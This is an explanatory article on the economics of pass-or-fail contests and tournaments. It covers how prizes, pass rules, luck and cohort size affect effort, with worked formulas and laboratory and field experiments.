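# Pass-or-fail contests: how prizes, cohort size and the pass rule shape effort

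## How a pass-or-fail contest creates incentives

A pass-or-fail contest divides its entrants into those who pass and those who do not. Promotions, licensing exams, grant rounds, college admissions and the "top seller" badges of online marketplaces all have this form. The margin does not count, so a candidate who passes a licensing exam by one point gets the same licence as one who passes by thirty.

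Economists treat pass-or-fail schemes as contests, which Chowdhury, Esteve-González and Mukherjee (2020), in *Heterogeneity, Leveling the Playing Field, and Affirmative Action in Contests*, define as games where players spend resources they cannot get back, and where spending more than others raises the chance of success. Tournament theory began as an attempt to explain pay. In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, Lazear and Rosen (1981) noted that a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, even though the person's skills have not tripled. They explained the president's salary as a prize that makes people in junior positions work harder. Models of all-pay auctions, where every bidder pays and only the top bidder gets the prize, grew partly out of research on lobbying, such as Hillman and Riley's *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*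 (1989). Economists later studied which contest rules an organiser should choose for a given aim.

### Entrants, places and luck

An entrant is a person or team that competes and chooses how much effort to put in. A cohort is a group of n entrants whom the contest compares with one another. If the rules fix in advance how many entrants will pass, that number is the number of places, m, and the pass rate is m divided by n. For example, a contest with 5 places for 20 entrants has a pass rate of 25 percent.

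Effort takes time or money or causes fatigue, and most models assume that each extra unit is at least as burdensome as the one before. Noise is the luck and measurement error that make an entrant's result differ from what ability and effort alone would produce. For example, an exam might include a question that the entrant happened to revise the night before.

### The basic rule

An entrant keeps adding effort until the next unit costs as much as it brings in. It brings in the prize multiplied by the rise in the chance of passing:

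$$c'(e) = V \times \frac{dP}{de}$$

Here c′(e) is the marginal cost of effort, or the cost of one more unit, V is how much better passing is than failing, and P is the chance of passing. What matters about P is how much it rises with extra effort, so someone with a 99 percent chance of passing and someone with a 1 percent chance can have equally little reason to work harder.

Suppose an exam has a pass mark of 60, a prize worth 1,000 for passing, and bell-shaped noise in scores with a standard deviation of 10 points. For a candidate whose expected score is 60, one more point of preparation raises the chance of passing by about 4 percentage points, so it is worth about 40. At an expected score of 50 it is worth 24, at 40 about 5, and at 30 less than 1. The value falls in the same way above the mark, so a candidate with an expected score of 80 has as little incentive to add effort as one with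 an expected score of 40.

The pass mark that gives the strongest incentive depends on how luck is distributed. Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang (2024), in *Tournaments with a Standard*, show that a fixed mark motivates equally able entrants most when it sits at the most common result. If luck follows a bell curve, half of them pass. But if the most common luck is also the worst possible, with a long tail of better luck above it, the strongest incentive comes from a mark that everybody reaches in equilibrium. Drugov and colleagues connect this to university performance reviews, in which almost all faculty "meet expectations".

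A field trial in Israel gives the basic rule some support. In *The Effects of High Stakes High School Achievement Awards*, Angrist and Lavy (2009) studied 40 schools with low pass rates for the Bagrut, the certificate that Israeli universities require. They offered students cash for earning it in 20 of the schools, chosen at random. Among students in the lower half by earlier scores, only 4 to 6 percent earned the certificate, and the offer made no measurable difference. Among girls in the upper half, about half of whom earned it, the estimated gain was roughly 21 percentage points. That figure is probably too high, since girls in the treated schools were already somewhat ahead the year before. When Angrist and Lavy allowed for lasting differences between schools, the estimate fell to 9 or 10 points. Boys did not respond, even near the cut, so being near the cut seems necessary for a response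 but not sufficient.

*The effect of financial rewards on students' achievement* (2010) reports a randomised experiment in which first-year university students could earn money by passing all the year's requirements. High-ability students did better and low-ability students did worse, and both effects had grown after three years. The basic rule can explain why students with little chance of passing would ignore the money, but not why they would do worse than without it. Some psychologists argue that rewards displace interest in the work itself. Angrist and Lavy looked for signs of this in later college enrolment, but found that girls near the cut enrolled more.

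The pattern also appears when schools, rather than pupils, have a target to meet. Chicago's 1996 accountability reforms and the federal No Child Left Behind law of 2002 both judged schools partly by how many pupils reached a proficiency standard. *Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) found that scores then rose for pupils in the middle of the range but not for the weakest. A teacher with limited hours has reason to spend them on pupils who could move from a fail to a pass.

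### Three pass rules

A fixed pass mark is a standard set in advance, which any number of entrants may reach. A percentile cut passes a fixed share of the cohort. A fixed number of places passes the best m entrants, however many enter. In a small cohort, all three rules can pass the same number of people. Suppose there are 20 entrants, a fifth of them reach the mark, the percentile cut passes the top 20 percent, and the third contest has 4 places. Each rule then passes 4 entrants. If the cohort grows to 200, and the newcomers are similar to the first 20 and put in as much effort, the first two rules each pass 40 entrants, while the third still passes 4.

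| Pass rule | Number who pass out of 20 | Number who pass out of 200 | Pass rate at 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pass mark | about 4 | about 40 | about 20 percent |
| Percentile cut | 4 | 40 | 20 percent |
| Fixed number of places | 4 | 4 | 2 percent |

The fixed mark and the percentile cut in the first two rows pass different numbers of people once entrants change how hard they work. If everyone in the larger cohort studies more and half of them now reach the mark, 100 pass under the fixed mark but still only 40 under the percentile cut. One entrant's extra work lowers somebody else's chance of passing under a percentile cut, but not under a fixed mark. With a fixed mark, however, the organiser gives up control of how many pass, and the number can be zero. In 2004 the US defence research agency DARPA held a 142-mile race for driverless cars. Drugov and colleagues recount that the best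 vehicle, from Carnegie Mellon University, covered 7.32 miles and nobody won the prize.

Lazear and Rosen showed that a firm can get the same effort from workers whether it judges them against a standard or against a rival, provided it sets the right prize for each method. They argue that the choice between the two depends on the cost of measurement. Salespeople's output is easy to count, so firms can pay them for it directly. An executive's contribution is hard to quantify, but a board may still be able to judge which of two executives did better.

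### A prize per winner or a prize budget

Contests also differ in whether V, the value of passing, depends on how many people pass. With a fixed prize per winner, V stays the same. With a prize budget, the organiser fixes the total and the winners divide it, so V falls as more people pass.

Under the percentile cut in the table, if each winner gets 1,000, the organiser's bill rises from 4,000 to 40,000 as the cohort grows. If the organiser instead splits a budget of 4,000 evenly, each winner's share falls from 1,000 to 100. Other things equal, the return on an extra unit of effort also falls tenfold. A university dean with a fixed pool of money for raises is in this second position. A fixed budget also makes contestants rivals even when the pass mark is fixed, because each winner gets more when fewer people pass.

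With a fixed number of places the distinction makes no difference as the cohort grows, since 4 winners share the same 4,000 either way.

### The noisy tournament

In a noisy tournament the best result wins, and results depend partly on luck. In the version that Lazear and Rosen set out, two workers of equal ability each produce an output equal to their effort plus a random draw. The higher output earns W₁ and the lower earns W₂. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing effort alone, both choose the effort e at which

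$$c'(e) = (W_1 - W_2)\, g(0)$$

By the basic rule, an extra unit of effort is worth the gap between the winning and losing prizes multiplied by g(0), the rise in the chance of winning. The function g is the probability density of the difference between the two draws of luck, so g(0) measures how likely the draws are to be almost equal. A little more effort changes who wins only when they are. If each draw is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, g(0) equals 1/(2σ√π). With a prize gap of 1,000 and σ of 10, an extra unit of effort is worth about 28, and doubling σ halves that to 14.

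Adding the same amount to both prizes does not change effort, only whether people enter. Equally able workers choose equal effort, so luck decides which of them wins, even when the contest makes them work hard.

When more than two entrants compete for one place, the tie that counts is with the luckiest rival. Ryvkin and Drugov (2019), in *The Shape of Luck and Competition in Tournaments*, build their analysis on this tie and find that extra rivals can raise or lower effort, depending on how luck is distributed. With m places, the tie is with the m-th luckiest rival. More noise generally reduces effort, but the effect depends on how noise is measured. In *How noise affects effort in tournaments*, Drugov and Ryvkin show that effort falls when the spread between all the points of the distribution widens, but that a larger variance does not always reduce it.

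Much of the literature uses another model, Gordon Tullock's lottery contest. In its simplest form, each entrant's chance of winning equals their share of everyone's total effort. Ryvkin and Drugov show that the lottery contest is mathematically a noisy tournament with one particular distribution of luck.

### The all-pay contest

The tournament formula breaks down when luck is too small. In an all-pay contest there is no luck at all: the highest effort wins for certain, and everyone bears the cost of their effort. Siegel (2008), in *All-Pay Contests*, gives a general version with n entrants and m identical prizes. Each entrant chooses a score, the m highest scores win, and in the basic case entrant i's expected payoff is

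$$u_i = P_i V_i - c_i(s_i)$$

where P is the chance of winning, V the value of the prize to that entrant, and c(s) the cost of reaching the score s, which the entrant pays win or lose.

Suppose two equal entrants compete for a single prize worth 1,000, which goes to whoever spends more on effort, and a unit of effort costs 1. Neither can settle on a predictable amount. If both planned to spend 500, either could win for certain by spending 501. If both planned to spend 1,000, either would do better to drop out, and the other could then win with almost nothing. In equilibrium, each picks an amount at random, with every amount between 0 and 1,000 equally likely. Together they spend an average of 1,000, the full value of the prize.

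Unequal entrants behave differently, but Siegel found a simple way to calculate their average payoffs. He ranks entrants by the highest score each would be willing to produce to win a prize for certain. With m prizes, the threshold is the highest such score for the entrant ranked m + 1. Entrants ranked above that one earn, on average, what they would get from winning with a score at the threshold, and everyone else earns an average of zero. For example, suppose there are two prizes and four entrants with equal costs, who value a prize at 1,000, 800, 600 and 400. The third entrant sets the threshold at 600, so the average payoffs are 400, 200, 0 and 0.

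The fourth entrant in this example does not try. This is an extreme case of discouragement, the fall in effort when winning becomes too unlikely to justify the effort. Hillman and Riley used the same logic to explain why few parties lobby for a political favour and why they spend little compared with its value.

In Siegel's model, entrants know one another's strengths. Many papers on contest design assume instead that each entrant knows only their own ability. Entrants then have no need to randomise, because their rivals are already unsure how able they are.

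### How informative a pass is

An employer or a customer often sees only that somebody passed. Bayes' rule gives what they can conclude:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{strong} \mid \text{pass})}{\Pr(\text{weak} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{\Pr(\text{strong})}{\Pr(\text{weak})} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{pass} \mid \text{strong})}{\Pr(\text{pass} \mid \text{weak})}$$

The last fraction, the informativeness of a pass, is the pass rate of strong entrants divided by that of weak entrants. If 80 percent of strong entrants pass and 20 percent of weak ones do, the ratio is 4. With these pass rates, 80 percent of those who pass are strong if half the cohort is strong, but fewer than a third are if only one entrant in ten is strong. The ratio can also change with the reward, because a bigger prize may lead weak entrants to work harder.

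A fail can be stronger evidence of an entrant's ability than a pass. Suppose 99 percent of strong entrants and half of weak ones pass an easy exam. A pass is then weak evidence, because strong entrants pass only about twice as often as weak ones, but weak entrants fail 50 times as often as strong ones.

### What a designer may want

Most contest models assume that the organiser wants the largest total effort, as Chowdhury and colleagues point out, but recruiters want to find the best candidate. A teacher may well care about total effort, while a company that needs one algorithm cares about the best single entry. Other organisers care about selection quality, meaning how well the winners match the ablest entrants, or about making a pass informative to outsiders. Some want to limit wasted effort, such as when applicants spend years cramming for a test that is of no further use to them.

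In theory, a pass-or-fail format can be the best choice for two of these aims, raising total effort and improving the best entry. *When Everyone Can Submit* (2026) studies how to split a prize budget by rank for either aim. Under its assumptions, the designer's gain is linear in the gaps between one rank's prize and the next, so it is best to put the whole budget into the gap that yields the most for the money. A prize scheme with only one gap pays all the winners equally and everyone else nothing.

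The best place for that gap depends on the designer's aim. *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (2025) finds that a designer who wants the highest individual effort should admit only two contestants and give one of them the whole budget. The answer is different for total effort, because admitting more contestants also changes how hard each of them works.

Selection quality can also conflict with informativeness. If a very hard exam passes 10 percent of strong candidates and 1 percent of weak ones, a strong candidate is 10 times as likely to pass as a weak one, but the exam still rejects nine out of ten strong candidates. Selection also requires effort. *Balancing Selection Efficiency and Societal Costs in Selective Contests* (2024) treats that effort as a loss to society and weighs it against the average ability of the people selected. A lottery is at one end of this trade-off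 because it requires no effort and passes strong and weak entrants equally often.

Valvassori Bolgè (2026), in *Optimal Large-Contest Design*, considers a very large cohort in which a fixed share of entrants can win. If the designer takes efforts as given and cares most about rewarding the top performers, the best rule is to pass everyone above a threshold. If the designer would rather not reward burdensome effort, the best rule is a lottery open to all. When entrants adjust their effort to the rule and the designer wants to maximize total effort, the best rule depends on noise. With little noise, the designer should set a threshold and draw the winners at random from those above it, because this brings in people who would stay out of a stricter contest. With more noise, the designer should pass the best performers, even though fewer people take part.

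## A promotion with more and more candidates

A firm has one senior post to fill and several equally able employees who want it. The employee with the best results gets the post, and results depend partly on luck. With two candidates, this is the noisy tournament described above. Adding candidates can make each candidate work less, the same or more, depending on what kind of luck the job involves.

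### The case for paying by rank

Lazear and Rosen compared such contests with other ways of paying workers. They argue that if a firm can observe effort cheaply, it should pay for effort, because workers then bear less risk from bad luck. If it cannot, workers may slack, and the firm may do better to pay for output, or by rank if output is also hard to measure.

Workers who do not mind risk lose nothing when a firm pays by rank. Suppose each unit of output sells for 10, each unit of effort adds one unit of output, and effort e costs the worker e²/2. Extra effort is worthwhile until the next unit costs 10, at e = 10. A firm that pays 10 per unit of output gets that effort, and average pay is 100. A two-person contest can produce the same result. Competition for workers pushes the average of the two prizes up to 100. If each worker's luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5,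 the tournament formula requires a gap of 177 between the prizes, so the winner gets about 189 and the loser about 11.

A larger gap would produce more effort, but the extra effort would burden the workers more than it was worth, and a competing firm could hire them away by offering a smaller gap. Lazear and Rosen compare the prizes to a fair bet in which each worker receives the average value of their output, 100, and stakes about 89 of it on the contest.

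The gap between the prizes has to grow with the amount of luck. If the standard deviation doubles to 10, the gap doubles to 354 and the loser owes the firm 77, which few employers could collect. Too little luck is also a problem. With a standard deviation of 2, the prizes would be 135 and 65. A worker who did nothing would still get 65, while one who put in 10 units of effort would average only 50 after the cost of the effort. Lazear and Rosen conclude that such contests are feasible only when chance plays a significant part.

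The number of candidates matters little in their analysis because the firm can adjust the prizes to match. In practice, a pay scale may fix the salary of the senior post while the number of candidates grows. The rest of this case therefore holds the prize constant and lets the cohort, n, increase.

### A tie with the luckiest rival

Suppose one candidate, Anna, puts in effort e while each of her n − 1 rivals puts in e\*. Let F(x) be the chance that a draw of luck is below x, and f(x) its probability density. If Anna's own luck is x, she beats any one rival with probability F(x + e − e\*), and she beats all of them with that probability raised to the power n − 1. Her overall chance of promotion is the average of this over her own possible luck:

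$$P = \int F(x + e - e^*)^{\,n-1} f(x)\,dx$$

To find the value of a little more effort, differentiate with respect to e. Equally able candidates choose the same effort in equilibrium, so then set e equal to e\*. The result is the equilibrium condition in Ryvkin and Drugov, with V for the prize:

$$c'(e^*) = V\,(n-1)\int F(x)^{\,n-2} f(x)^2\,dx$$

The expression (n − 1)F(x)ⁿ⁻²f(x) is the probability density of the luckiest rival's draw, where one of the n − 1 rivals draws x and the other n − 2 draw lower. The remaining f(x) is the density of Anna's own draw at x. The integral adds up Anna's ties with the luckiest rival over every level of luck. With two candidates, the formula reduces to Lazear and Rosen's.

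Extra effort is worth less to Anna as the cohort grows, because the luckiest rival gets luckier and Anna is less likely to have equally good luck. With a prize of 1,000 and luck that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, an extra unit of effort is worth about 28 to Anna against one rival, 23 against four, 15 against nine and 2.5 against 99. The luckiest of 99 rivals typically does about 25 points better than someone with average luck would, and Anna has less than a 1 percent chance of being that lucky.

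Going from one rival to two makes no difference in this example. Ryvkin and Drugov prove this is true whenever good and bad luck are symmetric, a result they credit to Gerchak and He (2003).

### Uniform luck and the lottery contest

Suppose luck is uniform, with every value between 0 and 4 equally likely. A candidate is then equally likely to match the luckiest rival's draw whatever that draw is, and the formula gives a return on effort of a quarter of the prize for any n. If the prize is 1 and effort costs e²/2, each candidate chooses an effort of 0.25 whether there are two candidates or ten. Ryvkin and Drugov show that uniform luck is the only kind for which effort is the same at every cohort size.

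This cannot continue forever. With n candidates, each has a 1/n chance of promotion, while the cost of effort stays at about 0.031. With more than 32 candidates, that cost exceeds the expected prize, so a candidate would do better not to try.

Effort falls with n in the Tullock lottery contest, where each candidate's chance equals their share of the total effort. With a prize of 1 and a cost of 1 per unit of effort, Anna's expected payoff is

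$$\frac{e}{e + (n-1)e^*} - e$$

Maximising this and then setting e equal to e\* gives

$$e^* = \frac{n-1}{n^2}$$

Each candidate's effort falls from 0.25 with two candidates to 0.16 with five and 0.09 with ten. Total effort still rises, from 0.5 to 0.8 and then 0.9, because the new candidates add more effort than the others cut.

In Ryvkin and Drugov's tournament version of this contest, effort e costs e²/2, and luck follows a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the good side. The table applies their formula to this kind of luck and four others, with a prize of 1 and the same cost of effort. The amount of luck in each row is set so that two candidates would each choose an effort of 0.25.

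| Kind of luck | Effort per candidate with 2, 5 and 10 candidates | Total effort with 2, 5 and 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 1.25, 2.5 |
| Bell curve | 0.25, 0.21, 0.14 | 0.5, 1.03, 1.36 |
| Lottery contest | 0.25, 0.16, 0.09 | 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 |
| Exponential | 0.25, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Heavy-tailed | 0.25, 0.05, 0.01 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.14 |

Extra rivals can also make each candidate work harder when good luck is more common than bad, as in a job where most projects go well and a few go badly wrong. Anna then has a good chance of matching the luckiest rival's draw. For example, if F(x) = x² between 0 and 1, the return on effort is a third higher with five candidates than with two. If the distribution of luck has a single peak, effort can rise at first and then fall. Ryvkin and Drugov give an example with a long tail of bad luck, in which effort is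 highest with four candidates, a fifth higher than with two.

### When total effort falls

In the last row of the table, ten candidates together do less than a third of the work that two would do. Whether this happens depends on the hazard rate of luck:

$$h(x) = \frac{f(x)}{1 - F(x)}$$

This is the density of draws at x divided by the share of draws at or above x. Engineers use the same ratio to measure, for example, how fast machine parts that have lasted ten years are failing at that age.

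If the cost of effort is quadratic, such as e²/2, total effort is proportional to the average hazard rate at the second-best draw of luck in the cohort. The hazard rate measures how likely the winner's draw is to be only just above the runner-up's, given that it is above. Total effort therefore depends on how often the top two candidates finish almost level.

Uniform and bell-shaped luck have a rising hazard rate. Extra candidates raise the runner-up's luck to a level where any better draw is usually only slightly better, so the top two finish closer together and total effort grows. Exponential luck has a constant hazard rate, so adding candidates does not change total effort.

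The hazard rate of heavy-tailed luck falls, at least among the best draws. In the distribution behind the last row of the table, one draw in a hundred is at least 99 times the median. With many candidates, the winner is usually far ahead of everyone else, so a little more work by anybody would rarely have changed the result. Ryvkin and Drugov mention sales of creative products and the financial sector as areas where such extreme luck is common. If the hazard rate falls throughout and costs are quadratic, a firm that wants the most total effort should consider only two candidates.

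The cost of effort also determines how strongly candidates react to a lower return. In one of Ryvkin and Drugov's examples, F(x) = x^0.75 between 0 and 1, and a third candidate reduces the return on effort by a fifth. With quadratic costs, each candidate cuts effort by a fifth, and three candidates still exert more effort in total than two. If costs grow only as effort to the power 1.5, each candidate cuts effort by 36 percent and total effort falls. People working close to their limit face steeply rising costs, so extra candidates should reduce their effort relatively little.

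Employees may not know how many colleagues management is considering. An employee who learns that she is a candidate should think a large contest more likely than she did before, because it includes more people. Suppose a firm is equally likely to consider two employees or eight. Anna, who knows that she is a candidate but not how many there are, should put the chance of eight at 80 percent. With the bell-shaped luck and the prize of 1,000 used earlier, an extra unit of effort is then worth about 20 to her. If she knew there were five candidates, the average of two and eight, it would be worth 23.

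The firm may not know what kind of luck the job involves. *Robust Tournaments* (2025) considers an organiser who chooses prizes to get the most effort under the worst possible distribution of luck, given a limit on how spread out luck can be. The worst case is an exponential distribution. The paper also warns that prize schemes designed for a known distribution tend to concentrate incentives at a few ranks, which may make them especially vulnerable if the organiser is wrong about luck. This concern applies to a single promotion, which concentrates all the incentives at one rank.

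### Experiments with larger groups

When luck is uniformly distributed, theory predicts that effort does not depend on the number of rivals. Orrison, Schotter and Weigelt tested this in 2004 with groups of two, four and six. Zou and Cai report in *Group Size Effect in Sequential Multi-battle Contests* that average effort did not change with group size.

List, van Soest and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Group Size in Tournaments*, studied how luck changes the effect of extra rivals on effort. Their theory predicts that effort rises with the number of contestants if good draws are common and falls if they are rare. They tested this in a laboratory, where they could control the theory's important features, and in a field experiment, where they used biological and economic models to work out which prediction applied. Zou and Cai list the study as having four contests and groups of two,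 four and eight.

List and colleagues report "substantial support" for their theory in both settings. In an earlier version of the paper, they more cautiously credited it with "a fair amount of explanatory power". Zou and Cai summarise the result as average effort falling when the number of contestants rises. That fits the prediction for luck with few good draws, but it is not evidence that extra rivals can make people work harder.

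Results for the lottery contest are mixed. Zou and Cai report that effort per person fell with group size in experiments by Sheremeta (2011) and by Morgan, Orzen and Sefton (2012). Lim, Matros and Turocy (2014) compared groups of two, four and nine and found that effort changed little.

Zou and Cai ran an experiment with 120 people in groups of three or six. Unlike a single promotion, each contest had several rounds, and the first player to win two received 1,000 tokens, worth $10. In the lottery version, the theory predicted that players would spend 140 tokens in the opening round in groups of three and 84 in groups of six. They spent 228 and 166, so effort per person was lower in the larger groups, as predicted, but far above the predicted amount in both. Players in groups of three lost an average of 282 tokens per contest, whereas the theory predicted an average gain of 95.

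### Adding a minimum standard

A firm may also refuse to promote anybody whose results fall below a minimum standard. Drugov and colleagues combine such a standard with a tournament and find that, if the distribution of luck has a single peak, effort is highest when the standard equals the most common result, or mode. The same is true of a fixed pass mark without a contest.

Anna now has to beat both her luckiest rival and the standard. Let x be the luckiest rival's draw, and let t be the luck that a candidate needs to reach the standard with equilibrium effort. A little more effort matters if Anna's own luck is close to the larger of x and t. If x is below the peak, setting t at the peak makes this more likely, because Anna's luck is more likely to be near the peak than near x. If x is above the peak, setting t at the peak changes nothing, while setting it above x would make a close result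 less likely. It is therefore best to set the standard so that t is at the peak, whatever luck the rivals have.

With two candidates, a prize of 1,000 and luck that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, the best standard raises the value of an extra unit of effort from 28 to 34. If effort e costs e², each candidate's effort rises from about 14 to 17. With ten candidates the standard has almost no effect, because all nine of Anna's rivals have below-average luck in only one contest in 512, on average.

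Each candidate has a one-in-two chance of missing the standard, so with two candidates the post stays empty a quarter of the time. Drugov and colleagues assume that the organiser cares only about effort and has little other use for the prize money. They note that an organiser who also wants to save money should set a higher standard. A firm that urgently needs to fill the post would presumably want a lower one.

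The distribution of luck can have several peaks, for example if some salespeople get booming regions and others get stagnant ones. The best standard is then at the highest peak or at one to its right, where results are better. The more unequal the prizes, the stricter the best standard tends to be. In an example with three contestants, the best standard is at the highest peak if there are two or three equal prizes, but at a smaller peak to its right if there is only one prize.

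If the hazard rate falls throughout, the best standard is again one that everybody meets in equilibrium. Drugov and colleagues find that the organiser then gets the most effort by dividing the prize budget equally among all who pass, which removes the competition.

### Equal ability and hidden talent

All these models assume that the candidates are equally able. Ryvkin and Drugov defend the assumption by arguing that competition is most intense among people of roughly equal ability, such as those who have already come through earlier rounds of selection. But the assumption also means that the luckiest candidate wins, so a promotion gives no information about ability.

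The "luck" in Lazear and Rosen's model can, however, include talent that nobody, including the worker, knows about yet, in which case winning a promotion is evidence of talent. If all the noise in the bell-curve example is hidden talent, the winner is on average 5.6 points better than a typical candidate when there are two candidates, and 15 points better when there are ten. A larger cohort can give the firm a better manager even though each candidate puts in less effort.

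Lazear and Rosen show that if workers know their own ability but firms do not, weaker workers will try to get into firms meant for stronger ones. If everyone's ability is known, a firm can use handicaps to let unequal workers compete efficiently. Without handicaps, a larger cohort can affect strong and weak entrants differently, even when the number of places grows enough to keep the pass rate the same.

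## A quiz that the top 70 percent pass

A teacher gives a high mark on a quiz to the top 70 percent of the class and a low mark to everyone else. When the class grows from 10 students to 100, the number of high marks grows from 7 to 70, so the pass rate stays the same. In the promotion described above, extra candidates made winning less likely for everyone. In theory, the larger class still changes effort here, giving strong students more reason to work and weak students less.

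Percentile cuts are common in education. Brownback (2014), in *A Field Experiment on Effort Allocation under Relative Grading*, cites an estimate that 79 percent of American law schools grade on a curve. When he wrote, the University of California guaranteed a place to the top 9 percent of the state's school leavers, and North Carolina offered favourable contracts to the top quarter of teachers in each school.

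### Rank in a small cohort and a large one

Suppose a student is at the 20th percentile of ability among everyone who might take the course, her classmates are a random draw from the same population, and the more able student always gets the better score. In a class of 10, she passes if at least 3 of her 9 classmates are less able than she is, which happens 26 percent of the time. In a class of 100, at least 30 of her 99 classmates have to be less able, which happens about 1 percent of the time.

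| Student's percentile in the population | Chance of passing in a class of 10 | Chance of passing in a class of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20th | 26 percent | 1 percent |
| 30th | 54 percent | 51 percent |
| 40th | 77 percent | 98 percent |

A large class resembles the population it comes from, so a student's rank in the class is close to her rank in the population. But a class of 10 can easily contain several unusually strong or weak students, which acts like noise in her rank even if the quiz measures ability perfectly.

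A pass from the larger class is therefore much more informative. In a class of 10, the student at the 40th percentile is three times as likely to pass as the student at the 20th percentile, but in a class of 100, the ratio is about 100.

In a large class, the passing score hardly varies from one group of students to the next, so a strong student who slips below its usual level will almost certainly fail. In a small class, she might still pass because her classmates happen to be weak. A small class also gives a weak student some hope that a modest effort will be enough. In a large class that hope almost disappears, which discourages him from trying.

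### Two bidders or twenty

*All pay auctions and group size* (Andreoni and Brownback, 2017) calculates how large these effects should be. In its all-pay contest, each entrant's value for the prize, v, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Entrants know their own value but not anyone else's, and they all bid at the same time. A high value can stand for high ability, because someone who values the prize twice as much behaves like someone who finds effort half as hard.

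In equilibrium, entrants with higher values bid more. Let B(v) be the equilibrium bid of an entrant with value v, and Z(v) that entrant's chance of winning. An entrant could also copy the bid of someone with a different value, w, and would then win with probability Z(w). The payoff would be

$$v\,Z(w) - B(w)$$

In equilibrium nobody gains by copying someone else, so this payoff must be highest at w = v. Setting its derivative to zero there gives

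$$B'(v) = v\,Z'(v)$$

This is the basic rule applied to bids. With two bidders and one prize, an entrant wins if the rival's value is lower, so Z(v) = v and B′(v) = v. Someone with a value of zero bids nothing, which gives

$$B(v) = \frac{v^2}{2}$$

With 20 bidders and 10 prizes, an entrant has to beat the tenth-best of 19 rivals. Z′(v) is then the probability density of that rival's value:

$$Z'(v) = \frac{19!}{9!\,9!}\,v^9(1-v)^9$$

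This density peaks around one half and is close to zero at both ends, so bids climb steeply among entrants in the middle and are nearly flat elsewhere. The table gives the predicted bids when values run from $0 to $20, as they did in Andreoni and Brownback's experiment.

| Value of winning | Bid with 2 bidders and 1 prize | Bid with 20 bidders and 10 prizes | Bid in an unlimited cohort where half win |
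|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $0.63 | $0.04 | $0 |
| $8 | $1.60 | $1.28 | $0 |
| $12 | $3.60 | $7.55 | $10 |
| $15 | $5.63 | $9.86 | $10 |
| $20 | $10 | $10 | $10 |

As the cohort grows, the hump narrows to a spike at the median. In the limit, everyone below the median bids nothing and everyone above it bids $10. If the winners bid less, entrants just below the median could profitably outbid them. Nobody needs to bid more, because the entrant at the median would pay at most $10. With an unlimited cohort, a percentile cut thus works like a fixed pass mark, since everyone knows in advance what it takes to pass.

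The bids for 2 and 20 entrants cross only once, at a value of about $8.48, where both are about $1.80. Entrants with lower values bid more in the contest with 2 entrants, and those with higher values bid more in the one with 20. The gap is widest for values around $14, and the most able entrants bid about $10 in both contests.

Twenty people in ten separate pairs should bid a total of $66.67 on average, while the same people in one large contest should bid $95.25. In this model, the average total equals the number of prizes times the average value of the most able entrant who does not win a prize. That value is $6.67 in a pair and about $9.52 in a group of 20. This entrant determines the total much as the entrant ranked m + 1 sets the threshold in Siegel's model.

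The pass rate also affects how much people bid. In an unlimited cohort, everyone who passes bids the most that the entrant at the cut would be willing to pay. If the top half pass, each of them bids $10, and the average over all entrants is $5. If the top 70 percent pass, they need to bid only $6 each, and the average falls to $4.20. If only the top 10 percent pass, they bid $18 each, but so few people try that the average is $1.80.

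### The same people in both contests

Andreoni and Brownback tested the model on 60 students at the University of California, San Diego, in three sessions of 20. In each of 15 rounds, every student drew a value of up to $20, then bid once in a contest against one random partner and once in a contest with all 20 students and 10 prizes. Comparing each student's two bids controls for differences in how aggressively people bid in general.

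The students bid 11.8 percent more in the large contest than in pairs, or 56 cents on average. The model predicted a larger increase of 43 percent, or $1.43. One reason for the gap is that students already bid far more in pairs than the model predicted. Their average bid there works out to nearly $5, compared with a predicted $3.33.

The split by ability also only partly matched the prediction. Students with values above $8.48 bid about $1.00 more in the large contest, and this gap grew slightly in later rounds. The predicted average gap over this range was about $2.75. Students with values below $8.48 were predicted to bid about 35 cents less in the large contest. They bid 8 cents less, which is not statistically different from zero. Andreoni and Brownback write in their summary that low types reduce their effort in larger contests, but the evidence is much stronger for the increase among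 high types. The estimated value at which bids in the two contests were equal was $6.71, so even some students well below the median bid more in the large contest.

The large contest also ranked people more accurately. Andreoni and Brownback compared every pair of bids and checked whether the person with the higher value had bid more. In equilibrium this is always true in both contests, but real bidders make mistakes. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, was 0.55 in the small contests and 0.59 in the large one.

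The improvement came from comparisons across the middle of the range, where the large contest makes bids differ more. Among the bottom half, the small contests ranked entrants better, with a tau of 0.37 against 0.29. This is consistent with the model, which predicts almost the same bid for all of them in a large contest. A large cohort therefore works well for separating those who should pass from those who should not, but poorly for ranking those who fail.

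### Quizzes graded in tens and hundreds

Brownback tested the idea in an intermediate microeconomics course at the same university, with more than 560 students. In each of five weeks, students had a day to take two short online quizzes. For each student, he randomly picked one quiz to grade in a random cohort of 10 and graded the other in a random cohort of 100. Students knew the cohort size before they started. The top 70 percent of each cohort got 3 points and the others got 1. The quizzes made up about 13 percent of the course grade.

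He measured effort by the time a student spent on each quiz, up to a limit of 30 minutes. Each student took both quizzes in the same class with the same teacher, so the comparison isolates the effect of cohort size, which a comparison of large and small classes cannot do.

Students spent 27 seconds longer on the quiz with the larger cohort, a difference of 3 percent. After Brownback corrected for the order in which students chose to take the quizzes, the difference was 46 seconds, or just over 5 percent. As in the laboratory, students put in more effort on average when the cohort was larger.

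The extra time did not measurably improve scores. Brownback notes that each quiz had only four questions and that some quizzes were harder than others, so a small improvement would have been hard to detect. The 5 percent figure also may not apply to a whole course, because students had both quizzes in front of them and may have moved time from one to the other. Brownback thinks that students who favour the larger cohort would also study more for it if it were the only one, but he accepts that his experiment did not test this.

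The model predicted that students below the 30th percentile, a grade point average of 2.72 in this class, would spend more time on the quiz with the smaller cohort. Most of them instead spent more time on the quiz with the larger cohort. As a group, they averaged 44 seconds longer on it, compared with 20 seconds for students above the 30th percentile, but the difference between the two groups was not significant. The preference for the larger cohort was strongest at a grade point average of about 2.4. Only the weakest 2 or 3 percent of students spent more time on the quiz with the smaller cohort.

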